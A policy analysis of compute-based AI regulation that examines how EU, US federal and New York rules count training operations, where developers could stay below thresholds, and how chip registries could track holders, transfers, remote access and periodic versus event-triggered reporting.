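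Numerical precision matters less for training runs than for clusters. The Commission counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally. Training a given model on a given dataset takes about the same number of operations at either precision, so lower precision mainly makes the run faster.

Under the 30% margin, an estimate of 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the 10^25 threshold, would be acceptable even if the true figure were 1.04 × 10^25. This is tolerable if the developer checks the total during the run, as any developer whose estimate is below the threshold should do under the guidelines.

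### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data

After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model on a smaller set of chosen examples. They may then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. If pre-training takes 7 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning takes 4 × 10^25, together they take 1.1 × 10^26.

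The European rule counts this total, and so does SB 53 as enacted. The American draft's definition of training includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, but its threshold applies to "any AI model training run", and the draft doesn't specify whether successive stages belong to one run. A developer could have argued that two stages were separate runs and that neither was reportable.

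Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the data is not public, developers must count the computation used to generate it, including for examples they discard. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best ten, and must count the computation for all 100. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on one takes about six. If the same model does both in this example, each token kept takes about 20 operations per weight to generate, because nine others are discarded, and six to train on. A rule that counted only training would leave out about three-quarters of the computation.

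The guidelines don't mention the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, but the computing used for these should count under their general rule, which covers all computing that contributes to the model's abilities.

Developers can leave out tests of the finished model, exploratory research and the training of separate models that score its answers. This keeps the accounting manageable, but two of the exclusions could let developers stay below the threshold:

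- Developers don't have to count the work of generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible. A developer could spend heavily on generating a dataset, publish it, and then train on it without counting that work.
- In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and the developer doesn't have to count the training of the larger model. Someone could train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, keep it private, and sell a smaller one with a counted total of 5 × 10^24. The smaller model would need no notice, even though it owes much of its ability to the larger one. Whether the larger model needed a notice would depend on the unclear rule about internal use.

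A registry could record these amounts on a separate line without adding them to the total. The regulator would then see when a model depended on a lot of computing that the total excluded.

### Runs that fit between two reports

The hardware formula also gives the length of a run. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so they reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A million H100s need about three days. The smaller cluster reaches the European threshold of 10^25 in about three days, and the larger one in about seven hours.

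A quarter lasts about 91 days, so the smaller cluster could complete three runs of 10^26 between two quarterly reports, and the larger one about thirty. If developers reported only past runs, the government could learn of a run almost three months after it began and two months after it ended. The American draft reduced this delay by covering activities planned for the next six months. A run would have escaped advance notice only if the company decided on it and finished it between two filing dates. The draft's introduction also calls for reports on activities that took place during the quarter, which would include such a run, but the clause on what a notification must identify mentions only planned activities. The final rule would have needed to resolve this inconsistency.

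Few developers with a million H100s would stop after three days, since they could train a much better model by continuing. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth doing. If a run takes longer than that, a competitor could start later, with better chips, methods and funding, and still finish first. At current rates of progress, the limit is about four and a half months, and a run of that length always includes at least one quarterly date. The runs most likely to fall between dates are those only slightly above the threshold and the few weeks of reinforcement learning that a developer adds to an existing model.

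The two-week European deadline suits such runs better, but it is still long compared with the fastest ones. The rule is useful because it also applies to expected crossings. If the deadline ran only from the moment of crossing 10^25, the owner of a million H100s could complete a run ten times as large and still have eleven days left to give notice.

### Runs split among sites or companies

None of the three laws ties a run to a single location, so a company that does half of a run in Ohio and half in Texas still has to add the halves together. Splitting a run this way can keep each site out of a hardware registry, but it doesn't change whether the company has to report the run.

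A run shared among companies is harder to handle. Suppose three companies each contribute 4 × 10^25 operations to one model, so that together they pass the 10^26 threshold but none does alone. The American draft applied to anyone "conducting" a run above the threshold. Its definition of a company included "any other organized group of persons", so the government could have treated the three as one group, but the draft did not specify which of them should file the report. In the European guidelines, the coordinator of a consortium is usually responsible for the model, though the consortium itself may be. A registry could avoid having to decide who must file by making every participant responsible until one files for all.

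### A series of runs on one model

When a company keeps training its own model, the European Commission treats the later work as part of the same model, even after release. A developer that pre-trains with 8 × 10^24 operations and adds 3 × 10^24 a year later has crossed the 10^25 threshold and must notify the Commission. Several products with different names can therefore share one entry if they come from the same pre-training run.

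When a different company continues the training, the Commission normally holds that company responsible for the new version only if its added training used more than a third as many operations as the original. If the company can't know or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

The one-third rule spares thousands of small companies that adapt existing models, but it can also let a model pass the threshold without anyone having to notify the Commission. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and publishes the weights, and company B adds 2 × 10^24. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. Under the guidelines, neither company has to notify, because company A stayed below the threshold and company B added less than a third. The Commission could still classify the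 model on its own initiative if it learned of it. It could also decide such a case differently, since the guidelines are not legally binding and describe the one-third rule as an indication. Checking the new total as well as the added share would close this gap.

### Runs that overshoot

A developer might plan a run of 9 × 10^25 operations, see that the model is still improving, and continue to 1.1 × 10^26. The extra work takes less than six days on 100,000 H100s. Under a threshold of 10^26, the developer would never have to report the run if the rule counted only the original plan, and would report it to the government after the work was over if the rule counted only the final total.

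The European guidelines cover runs that exceed their planned compute by requiring developers to keep monitoring both actual and expected use. The duty to notify arises when the developer decides to continue, because it then knows that the run will cross the threshold. The developer has two weeks to give notice, so the run could still finish first. A registry could require a short early notice for any plan within the 30% margin of error. For a threshold of 10^26, that means any plan above about 7.7 × 10^25. The regulator would then know about most overshooting runs before they began, and the developer would only need to update an existing entry.

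### Hiding a run in many small sites

So far the difficult cases have involved developers who report honestly but read the rules in their own favour. In a study published in May 2026, Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined whether a well-funded developer could hide a large run completely. Rahman models a run spread over many small sites with ordinary internet connections. Each site has no more computing power than 16 H100s, the registration threshold in the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed. The sites train separately for a while, then exchange compressed summaries of what has changed, so they need far less communication than a normal cluster. Rahman allows the developer up to two years and assumes the authorities are actively looking.

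The simulation suggests that such a developer could pass all the thresholds. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for 10^24 operations, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. The 10^25 figure is roughly three times the cost of doing the same work in one place.

The resulting models would also be worse than models normally trained with the same total compute. Small sites have limited memory, so the developer would have to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the hidden run of 10^26 would produce a model about as good as one from an efficient run of 2 × 10^25 in a single cluster. The hidden run would also need thousands of sites, and staff at many of them might reveal it.

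These figures are extrapolations. The largest published run using methods of this kind had about 73 billion weights and used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, and the experiments behind the main efficiency estimates were even smaller. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact numbers very uncertain above 10^26 operations. The model also makes some assumptions that favor the developer, such as an unlimited supply of good training data.

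For a national registry, the result for 10^25 is more worrying than the one for 10^26. A company is unlikely to spend billions of dollars on a worse model to avoid sending a notice. Spending $31 million is easier to imagine, especially if the notice brings expensive safety duties or the law forbids the run. The study also assumes a much stricter hardware rule than any country has adopted. Under the American draft, a cluster could have had tens of thousands of H100s without being reportable, so a developer could have avoided the cluster threshold by using a few sites and lost far less efficiency. Rahman notes that sites of that size are too large to hide from satellites or the power company, but seeing a data centre doesn't show that it is taking part in a run.

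Rahman favours a chip registry combined with inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and limits on the computing power and memory that an owner can hold without registering. Scattered training is inefficient, so it needs more chips than an ordinary run, and a registry that covers most chips is more likely to reveal that they are missing. Rahman finds monitoring internet traffic and limiting internet speed unpromising.

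### How many models, and is computing the right measure?

Far more models exceed 10^25 than 10^26. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports second-hand that the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the European threshold of 10^25 by May 2026. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it in the following months. Both figures are rough, since many developers don't publish their training compute.

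The higher American threshold excludes some prominent models. Rahman cites Epoch estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, and Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1. All three are above the European threshold but below the American one. In 2024 the Commerce Department believed that 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

The best argument for using operations as the trigger is that a developer knows roughly how many it will use before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. The Commission also points out that the figure combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. A government can check that number, at least roughly, against hardware and electricity records.

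The Commission accepts that the measure is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Better algorithms lower the computing needed for a given ability each year. Developers can also get better answers by letting a model do more work each time someone uses it, and the training total excludes that work. A narrow model, such as a speech-transcription system, may use a great deal of computing and pose little danger. But the separate American threshold for biological models, a thousandth of the general one, reflects a worry that these narrow models could be dangerous with much less computing.

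These objections are stronger when operation counts are used to decide which models are dangerous than when they are used to decide which runs a government should know about, because a registry is still useful if it includes some harmless runs. The European law allows errors in both directions to be corrected, since developers can contest the classification and the Commission can add models below the threshold. But the Commission has to learn about a smaller model from someone other than its developer, perhaps after release, so the power to add models doesn't replace early notice.

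There is pressure to raise the European threshold. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. The law is aimed at models that match the most advanced ones, but a fixed threshold of 10^25 will cover more and more models that no longer match them.

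Raising the threshold would also remove runs from the record, because the same threshold triggers both the notice and the safety duties. The notice is cheap, consisting mainly of an estimate and an explanation of how the developer reached it. Testing models, reducing their risks and protecting their weights cost much more. The Commission could ask for a change in the law to move the expensive duties to a higher threshold and leave the notice at 10^25. It would still hear about a run the size of GPT-5's before training began.

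## Who counts as the holder, and which changes of ownership must be reported

A notice about a training run names the developer, but the chips often belong to another company and may be housed in a third company's building. A chip registry therefore needs a rule for whom to ask when a chip is missing.

### Four companies and one chip

Four parties could each count as the holder of a single H100 in an Ohio data centre. The legal owner is the leasing company that bought the chip. The possessor is the colocation company that owns the building and rents out floor space, power and cooling. The operator is the cloud company that leases the chip, installed it in the building and controls the software on it. The remote user is an AI developer in London that rents the chip by the hour. These roles can overlap, since a cloud company that keeps its racks in a locked cage could also claim to be the possessor.

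Each company knows something different about the chip. The leasing company has the serial number on an invoice, but might not learn that the chip is gone until the lease ends. The colocation company knows how much power the racks draw and when someone removes equipment. The cloud company knows which chips work, which are out for repair and who is renting them. The developer knows what the computation is for, but usually doesn't know which chips ran it.

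If the definition of the holder is vague, the same chips can be reported twice or not at all. The American draft's cluster rule, for example, covered both acquiring a cluster and coming into possession of one. If a leasing company had bought 100,000 H100s and a cloud company had taken possession of them, both might have reported the cluster, and a government adding up the reports would have counted 200,000 chips. Or neither might have reported it, each assuming that the other had.

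The operator is the best holder for an installed chip because it can say where the chip is and show it to an inspector. But a chip in a warehouse has no operator, and an operator can go out of business. A workable rule would make the legal owner the holder by default and let an operator accept the role in the registry. If the operator gave up the role, the owner would become the holder again, so someone would always be responsible for the chip. The registry entry would still list the owner, operator and site separately.

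Under this rule, a transfer is a change of holder, so a sale is not always a transfer. Suppose the cloud company owns 10,000 chips, sells them to an investor and leases them back the same day. The chips have a new legal owner, but their holder, place and status stay the same. The registry should still record the investor's name, because the investor becomes answerable for the chips if the cloud company fails.

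American export law defines a "transfer (in-country)" as a change in the end use or end user of an item within one foreign country, so it can happen without a change of owner.

### Who learns of a change first

| Event | Who knows first | Who should report | What changes in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Seller and buyer | Both | The owner, and usually the holder |
| Lease | Owner and lessee | Both | The holder, if the lessee accepts the role |
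| Colocation | Operator | Operator, with the landlord confirming arrival | The place |
| Cloud rental | Cloud company | Cloud company, above a threshold | Nothing in the chip's entry; a separate entry for the customer |
| Merger | The merging companies | The surviving company | The holder of every chip the absorbed company had |
| Change of control | Buyer and seller of the shares | The holder, once the buyer of the shares has told it | The holder's parent company |
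| Insolvency | The court and the administrator it appoints | Administrator | Who acts for the holder |
| Seizure by a lender | Lender | Lender, with proof of its right | The holder |

A sale can take weeks. The parties might sign on 1 March, title might pass when the chips leave the warehouse on the 10th, and the buyer might receive them on the 24th. If the seller counted the sale from the 10th and the buyer counted it from the 24th, neither would be answerable for the chips during the two weeks between. The simplest solution is for the seller to remain the holder until the buyer takes delivery.

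Mergers and changes of control are easy to overlook because nobody sells any chips. In a merger, the surviving company usually takes over all of the other's assets, and a single filing can update thousands of registry entries. In a change of control, investors buy shares in the holder or one of its parent companies. Suppose a Chinese group buys a Singaporean company that holds 5,000 H100s. The holder's name, address and serial numbers in the registry would all still be correct, but export officials would care more about this purchase than about most chip sales.

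The holder may also be slow to learn who controls it. If one company owns 60% of a second, which owns 60% of the holder, the first has an economic stake of only 36% in the holder but can normally control it through the second. A rule that asked only for direct shareholders would miss the first company, and so would one that multiplied the stakes and asked for anyone above 50%. The duty to report should fall on the holder, which has an account with the registry, but whoever acquires control has to be under a duty to tell it. (Registers of company ownership already face this problem.)

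When a company becomes insolvent, the employees who filed its reports may have left. The court-appointed administrator is better placed to report, and has to list the company's assets for its creditors anyway. Comparing that list with the registry's entries would give the government a physical count at little extra cost. The timing would also be good, because the administrator may soon sell the chips in small lots to buyers the regulator has never dealt with.

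A lender that seizes chips can't rely on the borrower to help report the change of ownership. If the registry recorded the lender's claim when the loan was made, it could later accept the lender's report without the borrower's agreement. Without that record, the lender would have to produce a court order or the loan contract, and the regulator would have to judge whether the document was genuine. The chips might never move, since the lender could keep the same operator running them until it found a buyer.

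### When the buyer has to confirm

Both the seller and the buyer can report a sale to the registry. Relying on sellers alone works well for new chips because there are so few manufacturers. It works less well for resale, since a company that had lost 200 chips could falsely report selling them to another company without that company's knowledge.

Requiring only buyers to report sales gives the registry better evidence than relying on sellers. If the chips contain private keys, a buyer can prove that it has them by having each one sign a message, but a seller can't prove that it no longer has them. However, a buyer that doesn't want its chips registered can avoid it by not reporting the purchase.

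Under one proposal, the buyer must confirm every transfer before the registry changes its record. The seller reports what it has sent, the buyer reports what it has received, and the seller remains responsible for any chips the buyer hasn't confirmed. If a seller ships 1,000 chips and the buyer confirms 960, the other 40 stay in the seller's name. This gives the seller a reason to press for confirmation, and perhaps to refuse to deliver to a buyer that has no account with the registry. If buyers had to confirm within a set time, such as seven days after delivery, the regulator could see which sales to ask about.

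Resellers can't reasonably unpack and power up every chip, so they could confirm by scanning the serial numbers on the boxes, and the first company to install the chips could collect the signatures. The registry would also need to check who its account holders are, including the people behind a shell company. It could do this when a company opens an account and whenever the company's ownership changes, without repeating the whole check for each sale.

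Two-sided confirmation catches mistakes and fraud by one party, but not collusion. A smuggler's front company would confirm that it had received a shipment, and its entry would look the same as an honest one. Detecting collusion requires inspections and identity checks.

A refundable deposit would give honest buyers another reason to confirm their purchases. The manufacturer might pay a $2,000 deposit on a $40,000 chip and add it to the price, and the registry might return $400 a year for five years to the listed holder. A buyer that didn't register would lose the remaining payments, and the regulator could use an unclaimed payment to identify which company to ask about the chip. But a smuggler who could resell a chip at a large mark-up would probably accept the loss, so the deposit would improve the accuracy of ordinary companies' records more than it would help enforcement.

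Two confirmations would be excessive for small sales. A shop that sells one graphics card to a private customer could record the order number and close the entry. If a larger company later bought thousands of these cards second-hand, it should have to enter them again, because it has the staff to do so, unlike the private sellers.

### Two or three vendors, then everyone else

In 2024, the research organisation Convergence Analysis assessed a possible American chip registry and found that first sales would be far easier to cover than later ones. Nvidia and AMD together had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so the government could enforce registration at manufacture by working with two or three companies. Most other designers kept their chips and sold cloud access to them. A rule triggered only by sales would miss those chips, so manufacture or first installation has to be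 reportable too.

Requiring reports of later sales within the United States also has precedent. American companies already report transfers of certain military goods under a set of rules known as ITAR. Convergence Analysis found no precedent for requiring foreign companies to report sales between themselves. The United States could try to do this through its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. A company that didn't report could lose access to American suppliers and to future chips. Convergence Analysis called this use of the rule a "drastic expansion" and expected allies to object to American surveillance of their companies.

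Funding was another obstacle. Convergence Analysis thought a president could order the Bureau of Industry and Security to set up a registry but couldn't give the bureau, which was already severely underfunded, more money without Congress. The organization expected the executive branch to take an interest in a registry soon, mainly to reduce smuggling to China. More than two years later, the Commerce Department has extended licensing instead.

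That extension makes the legal obstacle look somewhat smaller than it did in 2024. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the November 2026 rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to, or transfer them within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies. A sale between two Malaysian companies can therefore require a US licence, and the US government learns of the sale from the application before the chips change hands.

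The United States evidently claims the power to regulate some sales between foreign companies. But it has used that power in places where it sees a high risk of diversion, whereas a registry would need reports from everywhere. A German company that sold 2,000 chips to a French one would have to report the sale even if the sale needed no licence. Reporting is less of a burden than applying for a licence, but many more companies would have to do it, most of them in allied countries. Convergence Analysis's political objection therefore remains strong. Allied governments could run their own registries and exchange entries, which would avoid most of the jurisdictional problem but take longer to negotiate.

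### Customers who never touch the chip

Even a complete record of holders would leave out remote users. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

Recording each rental as a transfer would overwhelm the registry. If every chip in a cluster of 100,000 had a new user each day, there would be 36.5 million changes a year, nearly all of them irrelevant to large training runs. It makes more sense to report only large customers, separately from changes of ownership.

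The Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any who used their machines to train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Companies would have had to report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. The duty to report AI training rested on Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked, and the draft appears never to have taken effect.

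The draft depended on the cloud company knowing what its customer was doing. A cloud company sees how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but it can't easily tell training from other heavy use, and many customers would object if it looked at their data. A threshold in chip-hours would avoid this problem. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million hours of H100 time, and a cloud company can count those hours from its bills. But some reports would concern customers who were only running finished models. A customer could also rent 3 million hours from each of three companies and stay below the threshold at all of them, so the regulator would need a lower threshold and a way to match customer names across companies.

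The *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026), which the House took up on 12 January 2026, would give the Commerce Department a broader power to regulate remote access to controlled items as it does exports. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It doesn't require cloud companies to report anything, though the department could presumably ask for reports as a condition of a licence.

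According to Mondaq's *House passes Remote Access Security Act*, the House passed the act by 369 votes to 22, and cloud companies were worried because they had worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that selling computing power over a network was not an export. The bill then went to the Senate's banking committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that a separate Senate version, S. 3519, defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly.

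On 12 November 2026, three House committee chairmen called for the bill to go into the annual defence legislation, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access*. In early December, The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, still described it as a proposal.

The department has meanwhile used its existing power over chips. Its January 2026 rule on individual review of chip sales to China requires applicants to list remote users in China, Belarus, Cuba and certain other countries (Federal Register, 2026). ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* specifies that the list covers intended customers for rented computing infrastructure. Applicants must also describe how the buyer will check its customers' identities. These requirements apply only to sales that need individual review, and the list goes out of date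 when the buyer signs a new customer, unless the licence requires updates.

The rule on foreign data centres that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies based on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese group can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. If a Chinese group buys one of a data centre's large customers, the data centre may therefore need a new authorisation, even if its chips, its contracts and the customer's name stay the same.

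Much of the resulting information stays with companies, so officials have to know which exporter to ask, and they may not ask until something has gone wrong. According to the National Law Review, the bureau expects exporters to obtain and keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead. Exporters that ship without a licence must also warn the recipient that a later change of use may need one. A registry could similarly require each seller to tell the next buyer about registration.

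Data centres already renting chips to Chinese or other restricted companies have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Vanguard USA reports that those without one face future export restrictions. The department maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited these rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) questions this, because those rules banned exports "for an entity" based in China without expressly including computing delivered as a service. A company might therefore have rented out chips for three years believing this was legal. A duty to report customers would be just as vague if it didn't define what it means to provide computing "to" or "for" someone.

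The rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it probably doesn't cover an American company that rents out chips in Ohio to a customer in Shanghai. The Remote Access Security Act would cover this if it passed. Neither would cover a large American customer using an American data centre, though a national registry of training runs should include such customers too.

### New York's register of developers

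New York has gone further than Washington in registering AI companies, though its law covers developers and doesn't require them to report their chips. From 1 January 2027, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended in 2026, will require a "large frontier developer" to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York has already opened a registration portal, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says developers including OpenAI and Anthropic must use it by the date the law takes effect.

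The statutory text in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a developer to renew its statement every two years, when ownership of the model changes, or when the information in the statement materially changes, "whichever occurs earlier". A developer that registers on 1 January 2027 and sells its model that August can't wait until 2029 to renew. The section sets no deadline in days for renewing after a sale or a material change, but the state can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file or to correct false information.

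The statement names the developer, its offices in New York and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. If the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50% or more, so it will often be empty. If an investor in a private company raised a stake from 10% to 40%, that would probably be a material change, because a new statement might have to show it. However, the law requires a list of names and doesn't mention listing the size of each stake. The same purchase at a public company would not appear in the statement.

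A developer can also become subject to the registration requirement when another company buys it. If a group with $2 billion in revenue buys a company with $100 million in revenue that has trained a frontier model, their combined revenue exceeds the $500 million threshold. The developer probably has to register, even though its model and its own revenue have not changed.

The law is less clear about someone who buys only the model. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A company that only bought the finished weights doesn't obviously fit, so the seller might report the sale without the buyer having to register. However, the penalty clause applies to "any person" who operates such a model without a current disclosure. The state office that runs the register can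 write rules to implement the act, and these could require the buyer to file its own statement before the seller's entry closes.

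## Reporting on fixed dates or when something changes

A New York developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner. The two-year renewal is a periodic report, due on a fixed date whether or not anything has changed, while the renewal after a change of owner is an event-triggered report. The choice between them affects how soon a government learns of a change and whether it can tell a company with nothing to report from one that is ignoring the rules.

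### The timetable in the American draft

Under the Commerce Department's 2024 draft, published in the Federal Register, companies would have reported by e-mail on four fixed dates: 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each e-mail would have listed the large runs and cluster acquisitions planned for the next six months. Because the dates were only three months apart, a cluster purchase planned for 1 September would have appeared in both April and July. The Bureau of Industry and Security could have compared successive e-mails to see which plans had slipped or disappeared.

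Unplanned events would have taken longer to appear in reports. Suppose a company unexpectedly acquires a cluster on 1 January by taking over a bankrupt rival. According to the draft's introduction, each report also covers activities in the quarter just ended. The 15 January filing would therefore cover October to December, and the acquisition would first appear on 15 April, 104 days later. An acquisition on 31 March would appear in the same filing after only 15 days. If such events are equally likely on any day, the average delay is about 60 days. Requiring each filing to be up to date on the day the company sends it would cut the average to about 46 days, but would give companies no time to finalize their records.

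The first e-mail would have contained little detail. The bureau would have replied with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to correct it, and another 14 if it was still incomplete. If the bureau asked it to clarify an answer, the company would have had seven days to respond and could have asked for an extension. The draft set no deadline for the bureau.

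Under these deadlines, a company that decided on 16 January to buy a cluster would have reported the plan on 15 April. Even if the bureau replied instantly at every stage, the company's full answers, with one correction and one clarification, might not have arrived until 5 June. That is 140 days after the decision, nearly five times as long as 100,000 H100s need for a run of 10^26 operations.

### Seven quarters of nil reports

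After a quarter with reportable activity, a company with nothing new to report would still have had to file a short statement saying so, called a nil report, in each of the next seven quarters. It could then have stopped filing until it had new activity to report. Seven quarters is 21 months, long enough to cover most gaps between large projects.

The draft was unclear about what a nil report would mean. Its introduction describes a company affirming that it has "no additions, updates, or changes" to its last report. The proposed regulation requires an affirmation of no "applicable activities", which for hardware means acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large cluster, but not selling one. A company could therefore have bought a cluster in one quarter, sold it in the next and truthfully affirmed no applicable activities for the quarter of the sale. An American buyer of the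 whole cluster would have had to report it. But if the seller had split it into lots below the threshold, perhaps nobody would have reported anything, and the bureau's record would still have shown the cluster.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked in its comment on the draft (*CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final*, 2024) whether a company would have to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, proposed that companies give full details once and afterwards only affirm that the cluster was still operating (CCIA, 2024).

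CCIA made this proposal to reduce paperwork, but it would also have produced a better record. A company's confirmation that it still operates a cluster gives the government information about that cluster, which a report of "no applicable activities" doesn't. For the same reason, a chip registry should require holders to confirm their chips for as long as they have any, and shouldn't let nil reports lapse after seven quarters.

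### The case for reporting events as they happen

The argument for event-triggered reports is that some changes call for a quick response, including suspicious sales, thefts and some surprises during training. If a company sells 5,000 H100s to a buyer with a false address, investigators have a better chance of finding the chips in the first week than after 60 days. Most changes in a registry aren't urgent. If one well-known cloud company sells a batch of old chips to another, a government loses nothing by learning of it in the next quarter.

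The argument also assumes that the person who has to report knows about the change in time. The parties to a sale or merger usually do, because they plan and document it. But the holder often doesn't know in time about a theft, which may go undiscovered for months, or about a change of control further up a chain of companies.

A third premise is that the delay under fixed dates comes from waiting for the next date, not from preparing the report. This seems right for simple changes such as a sale, where the seller has the serial numbers and the buyer's name on the invoice and could send both within a day. It is less convincing for a report on how a company protects its model weights, which may take weeks to write whatever triggers it.

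The last premise, and probably the weakest, is that someone in the government will read the report and be able to act on it. Convergence Analysis's worry about the bureau's funding applies here too, because a report that arrives in two days but goes unread for two months is no faster than a quarterly one. A government that wants event-triggered reports has to pay for staff to read and handle them, or at least for software that picks out the urgent ones.

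The case is strong where all four premises hold, and two comments on the American draft made it for developments in AI models. In the Future of Life Institute's comment, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) asked that companies report unforeseen behaviour within one week of discovering it and again in the next quarterly report. Chaudhry defines unforeseen behaviour as a dangerous capability that nobody would reasonably have expected from the company's planned activities. In *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) warned that quarterly reports might miss rapid breakthroughs and recommended requesting reports outside the schedule.

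A company that must report unexpected capabilities within a week has to do so even if the government suspects nothing, but it also has to judge which capabilities were unexpected. Reporting only when the government asks avoids that judgement, but officials have to know there is something to ask about.

Event-triggered reports also record temporary changes that fixed-date reports can miss. Suppose a company lends 1,000 chips to a partner on 5 February and gets them back on 20 March. A quarterly statement of its holdings on 31 March would be correct but would not show the loan. A quarterly list of changes would include it, but a government would learn of it only after the chips had come back.

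### What silence means

The main objection to event-triggered reports is that a government can't interpret their absence. If a holder reports nothing for a year, the record looks the same whether nothing reportable happened or the holder broke the rules.

Fixed reporting dates make it easier for a regulator to notice missing reports. Suppose a registry has 500 holders, who must report only when something changes. If 40 of them sell chips in one quarter and 36 report it, the regulator cannot tell from those reports that four are missing. If all 500 must instead file a statement by 15 April, even if nothing has changed, and 480 do so, the regulator has a list of 20 companies to telephone on 16 April. Some will have forgotten and some may have closed, but a few may be the companies the regulator most wants to find.

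Requiring nil reports also means that a dishonest holder can't hide a sale just by staying silent and later calling the omission an oversight. An employee has to make a false statement on a particular date, which is easier to prove and harder to excuse. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, noted that breaking the draft rule could have led to civil and criminal penalties, and contrasted the rule with the companies' voluntary commitments, under which they decide what to share and when.

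Nil reports have two weaknesses. First, they can come only from companies that the government already knows about. The American draft required them only after a company had filed a first notification, so a developer that never filed would have owed no nil reports and would not have appeared on any list of late filers. Second, they can become routine, and a clerk who has confirmed "no change" many times may do so again without asking anyone in the data centre.

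When holders report only changes, silence is more suspicious from some than from others. A reseller that normally makes 50 sales a quarter ought to attract attention if it suddenly reports none. But if each chip changes hands on average once in five years, the owner of a single chip has about an 82% chance of having nothing to report in a given year, so a year of silence is hardly evidence of a hidden sale. Many large holders also buy chips in one delivery and keep them for years, and their honest silence would look just like that of a company hiding sales.

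### A model of how records go wrong

A simple model shows how much these differences could matter. Its inputs are invented because real data is lacking. Each chip changes hands at random, on average 0.2 times a year, and the parties fail to report 10% of these transfers. The registry starts with no errors.

With event-triggered reports alone, a chip's record is wrong if its most recent transfer went unreported. The chance that a chip has changed hands at least once after t years is 1 − e^(−0.2t), and in one case in ten the latest transfer is missing from the record. So

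share of wrong records = 0.1 × (1 − e^(−0.2t))

This gives a share of 1.8% after one year and 6.3% after five. The share levels off at 10% because reports of later transfers correct some earlier mistakes.

That correction depends on how the registry treats a report from a company it doesn't list as the chip's holder. Suppose company A sells a chip to B without reporting it, and B then reports selling it to C. If officials accept B's report and ask A and B what happened, they discover the missing sale and fix the record. If the software rejects the report, the record stays wrong for good, and the share of wrong records reaches 9.5% after five years and keeps rising. The registry should therefore accept such reports and mark them for investigation.

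A complete count once a year would find every error and reset the share to zero. The share would then climb back to 1.8% by the next count, averaging about 0.9% over the year.

Quarterly reports fail in a different way, by going out of date. Suppose that every holder truthfully lists all its chips at the end of each quarter and files the list 15 days later. No sale stays hidden, but the record is on average about 60 days old. Sales over 60 days equal about 3.3% of all chips, but a few chips are sold twice, so about 3.2% of records are out of date at any moment.

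| Design, with the invented inputs | Records wrong or out of date |
|---|---|
| Event-triggered reports alone, after one year | 1.8% |
| Event-triggered reports alone, after five years | 6.3% |
| Event-triggered reports and a complete yearly count | 0.9% on average |
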